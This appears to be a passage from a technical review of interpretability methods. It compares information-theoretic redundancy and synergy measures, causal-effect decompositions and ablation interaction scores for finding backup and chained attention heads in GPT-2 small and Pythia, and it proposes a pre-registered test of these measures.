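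Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which have a positive slope and reinforce the core. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91% of the variance at two other doses, depending on the model. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all seven as counterweights. The 52-to-16 ratio may not hold more widely, because they selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Their main experiments also used only one task.

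A counterweight is active in the intact model, so PID can detect its information, which it cannot do for a silent backup. But the atoms would not show that it is a counterweight, because a relay and a counterweight can both vary closely with the core and have the same redundancy with it. Weakening the core reduces the relay's support for the verdict but increases the counterweight's support.

The dose also shows how much the kind of ablation matters. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, setting it to zero on the true statement corresponds to λ = −4, far beyond the −1 that would replace "true" with "false". Ahmad and colleagues point out that standard ablations give every prompt a different dose, which the experimenter does not choose.

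Dormant backups and standing opposition may both occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero. Removing the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the backups' inputs did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups seem to react to something less direct.

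The relation between two heads can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M. These heads help the model work out the meaning of ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, removing both did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

None of these self-repair studies reports PID atoms for the heads it ablates. The studies by Urbina-Rodriguez and Zhang and their colleagues ablated heads ranked by their atoms, but they removed the heads cumulatively, so their results do not show whether a pair's atoms predict whether its heads compensate for each other. Other work may have measured both atoms and compensation on the same heads.

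### Decomposing the effects of interventions

One response is to decompose causal effects instead of information. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, starts from the maximal average causal effect (MACE). This is the largest change in the average outcome Y that someone can produce by setting a group of variables S:

```
MACE(S;Y) = maximum over a, b of  ( E[Y | do(S=a)] − E[Y | do(S=b)] )
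```

E stands for the average, and do(S=a) means that the experimenter sets S to a, whatever value it would otherwise have had. The redundant effect is the smaller of the two single effects, as in MMI, and Möbius inversion gives the rest:

```
Red  = min{ MACE(S1;Y), MACE(S2;Y) }
Unq1 = MACE(S1;Y) − Red
Syn  = MACE(S1,S2;Y) − MACE(S1;Y) − MACE(S2;Y) + Red
```

Take an AND gate whose inputs are independent and equal 1 with probability p. Setting the first input to 1 gives an average output of p, and setting it to 0 gives 0, so its MACE is p. The second input has the same value, and setting both changes the output by 1. The redundancy is therefore p and the synergy is 1 − p − p + p = 1 − p. The same calculation gives the other gates:

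| Gate | Redundant | Unique to first input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | p | 0 | 1 − p |
| OR | 1 − p | 0 | p |
| XOR, p = 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of the first input | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Jansma proves that these atoms are never negative. The same method works for more variables, but the number of atoms limits it to about five in practice.

Two variables have redundant causal power when either is enough to *change* the outcome. This differs from a backup, where either is enough to *preserve* it. When both inputs to the OR gate are usually 1, they back each other up, since either one normally keeps the output at 1 without the other. Yet at p = 0.9 the decomposition gives 0.9 of synergy and only 0.1 of redundancy, because turning the output off usually requires changing both inputs.

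Applying the formula to the three networks with identical activations confirms this. The outcome is 1 for Mary, 0 for John and 0.5 for a guess.

| Network | Redundant | Unique to head 1 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers read only head 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Later layers add both outputs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 copies head 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The decomposition distinguishes all three networks, which no PID of the normal activations can do. But it gives the most redundancy to the chain, which fails when either head is removed, so anyone using these atoms to find backups would have to look for synergy instead.

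Jansma's redundancy also inherits the weakness of MMI. Suppose each of two heads can independently add 0 or 1 to a logit. Each has a MACE of 1 and the pair has 2, so the decomposition gives 1 unit of redundancy, 1 of synergy and nothing unique. Yet the heads do not interact, because the amount each adds does not depend on the other. The same problem arises in the two-bit copy, and it matters here because a transformer also adds up its heads' outputs. Jansma acknowledges the criticism of MMI and says that other definitions of redundancy could replace it.

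In the language-model example, Jansma intervened on input words rather than components. He appended words to openings such as "this movie is" and recorded the change in the positivity logit of DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify sentiment. He used a signed version of the effect. Across 25 openings, "horribly bad" had strong negative redundancy, "really bad" had a negative effect unique to "bad", and "not bad" had strong positive synergy. To illustrate the synergy with hypothetical numbers, suppose "not" changes the logit by −2, "bad" by −4 and the two together by +1. The redundancy is −2, the strongest effect that both words achieve, and the synergy is 1 + 2 + 4 − 2 = 5. The results match the meanings of the phrases, so the method works on a real model. Jansma suggests intervening on the internal computations of language models as a natural next application.

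Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, take the opposite approach and use only observations. Their method, SURD, decomposes the uncertainty about a variable's future:

```
H(future) = redundant + unique + synergistic + leak
```

The first three terms are information that past observations provide about the future, and the leak is what those observations leave unexplained. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues prefer observation because interventions can be expensive, unethical or impossible, as with the stock market of 2008, and may force a system out of its natural state. They tested SURD on 17 systems, from predator–prey models to turbulent flows, and report that its results were consistent with the known dependencies in all of them.

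Jansma objects that causality concerns the effects of interventions, which the joint distribution alone does not determine. The three networks support his objection. If the answer appears one step after the heads' outputs, SURD receives the same data from each network and must return the same result. The practical case for observation is also weaker here, because researchers can ablate a network's components easily and as often as they like. The concern about unnatural states still applies, as the dose of −4 showed.

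Jansma also objects that SURD considers redundancy only between single variables. With three variables, SURD has 11 terms besides the leak, while the lattice has 18 atoms. Information that one head shares with a pair of heads has no term of its own, so SURD counts it elsewhere.

### Interactions between ablations

A simpler alternative needs no definition of redundancy. Let D1 and D2 be the damage from removing each head alone, and D12 the damage from removing both. Their interaction is

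```
J = D12 − D1 − D2
```

J is positive when each head matters more once the other is removed, as with a backup, and negative when each matters less, as in a chain. In the three networks with identical activations, J is 0, +50 and −50 percentage points of accuracy, so it distinguishes them as the common reading requires.

For larger groups, Möbius inversion gives one interaction for every non-empty subset of components, so four heads have 15 terms, compared with 166 atoms in PID. Gong and colleagues prove that their score for backups is based on the sum of all interactions between a head and the removed group. The effect of a head after that removal therefore includes interactions of every order, with no need to compute each one. They also cite Aghilar and colleagues (2026), who combine this kind of intervention with a decomposition into redundancy and synergy.

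In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that J was positive for head 2 of layer 10 and the name movers. It was negative for all 36 pairs in which one head detects the repeated name, or helps to detect it, and a later head uses this information. Those pairs form chains, so one would expect their activations to share information, and someone applying the common reading could mistake them for backups.

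Interactions between heads can be large enough to reverse a group's effect on the output. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name when it is missing.

Removing an important head can also have little effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues put the normal output of one name mover into a run on a prompt without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 2.575. When they removed the same output from a normal run, it fell by only 0.294. The gap between these two effects is the interaction between this head and the rest of the model.

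These values also depend on the researcher's choices. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a head and the rest of the model is zero if the later computation is linear, and that it tends to be small if the replacement activation is close to the original. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing their output, and again by the effect of restoring it. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.92 when the replacement prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it contained no repeated name.

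J also depends on the output scale. Suppose each of two heads adds 2 to the logit difference. Removing one lowers it by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so J is zero. The probability of the correct name is 0.982 with both heads, 0.881 with one and 0.5 with neither. On this scale, J is 0.482 − 0.101 − 0.101 = 0.28, which looks like a backup even though the heads' contributions to the logit difference simply add.

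Like co-information, J is a net figure. If two heads back each other up on half of the prompts and form a chain on the other half, the average J can be zero. Researchers should therefore report how J varies between prompts. A positive J shows only that losing one head makes the other more important, not that the two carry the same information.

### A test on the same pairs of heads

A researcher could test the common reading by stating how atoms and interactions should be related, then computing both for the same pairs. GPT-2 small would be a good place to start because its circuit for indirect object identification contains known backups and chains. She could use prompts in which the answer is Mary or John equally often. The sources would be the two heads' outputs, each projected onto the direction that favours Mary over John, and the target would be the model's answer.

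With four bins per head and two possible answers, the rule from Lorenz and colleagues requires more than 4 · 2 · 16 = 128 prompts, so 1,000 would be well above the minimum. Comparing BROJA and MMI would show how much the atoms depend on the definition, and shared exclusions would add a measure from a different family.

She would then ablate each head alone and both together on new prompts, measuring damage by the logit difference. Replacing a head's output with its average over the prompt and the same prompt with the names swapped would keep the dose at zero. But interactions tend to be small for such similar prompts, so she should repeat the test with replacement outputs from prompts in which no name repeats.

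On the common reading, J should rise with a pair's share of redundancy and fall with its share of synergy. A researcher testing this might require a rank correlation with J of at least 0.3 for redundancy and at most −0.3 for synergy, and publish these thresholds before running any ablation.

The main test should use pairs of heads from the same layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 792 pairs. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so at a given token neither can copy the other or react to its removal. Later components can still respond, and a second run that holds those components at their normal outputs would show how much they contribute to J. Pairs from different layers would form a separate test, in which chains, where one head feeds the other, should produce high redundancy with a negative J.

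Three comparisons would guard against a misleading success:

- Pairs with similar single-ablation effects would show whether the atoms add anything to D1 and D2.
- Co-information would show whether the redundancy function adds anything. If co-information predicts J equally well, the extra definition has not helped.
- Randomly reassigning the ablation results among the heads of each layer would give a baseline. An ordinary significance test would be too optimistic, because each head belongs to 11 same-layer pairs.

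If the predictions hold for same-layer pairs but fail across layers, the atoms can identify heads that contribute the same signal in parallel, but not heads that respond when another head is ablated. If the predictions also fail within layers, redundancy would be a poor guide to which heads one can safely remove, at least for this task and these ablations.
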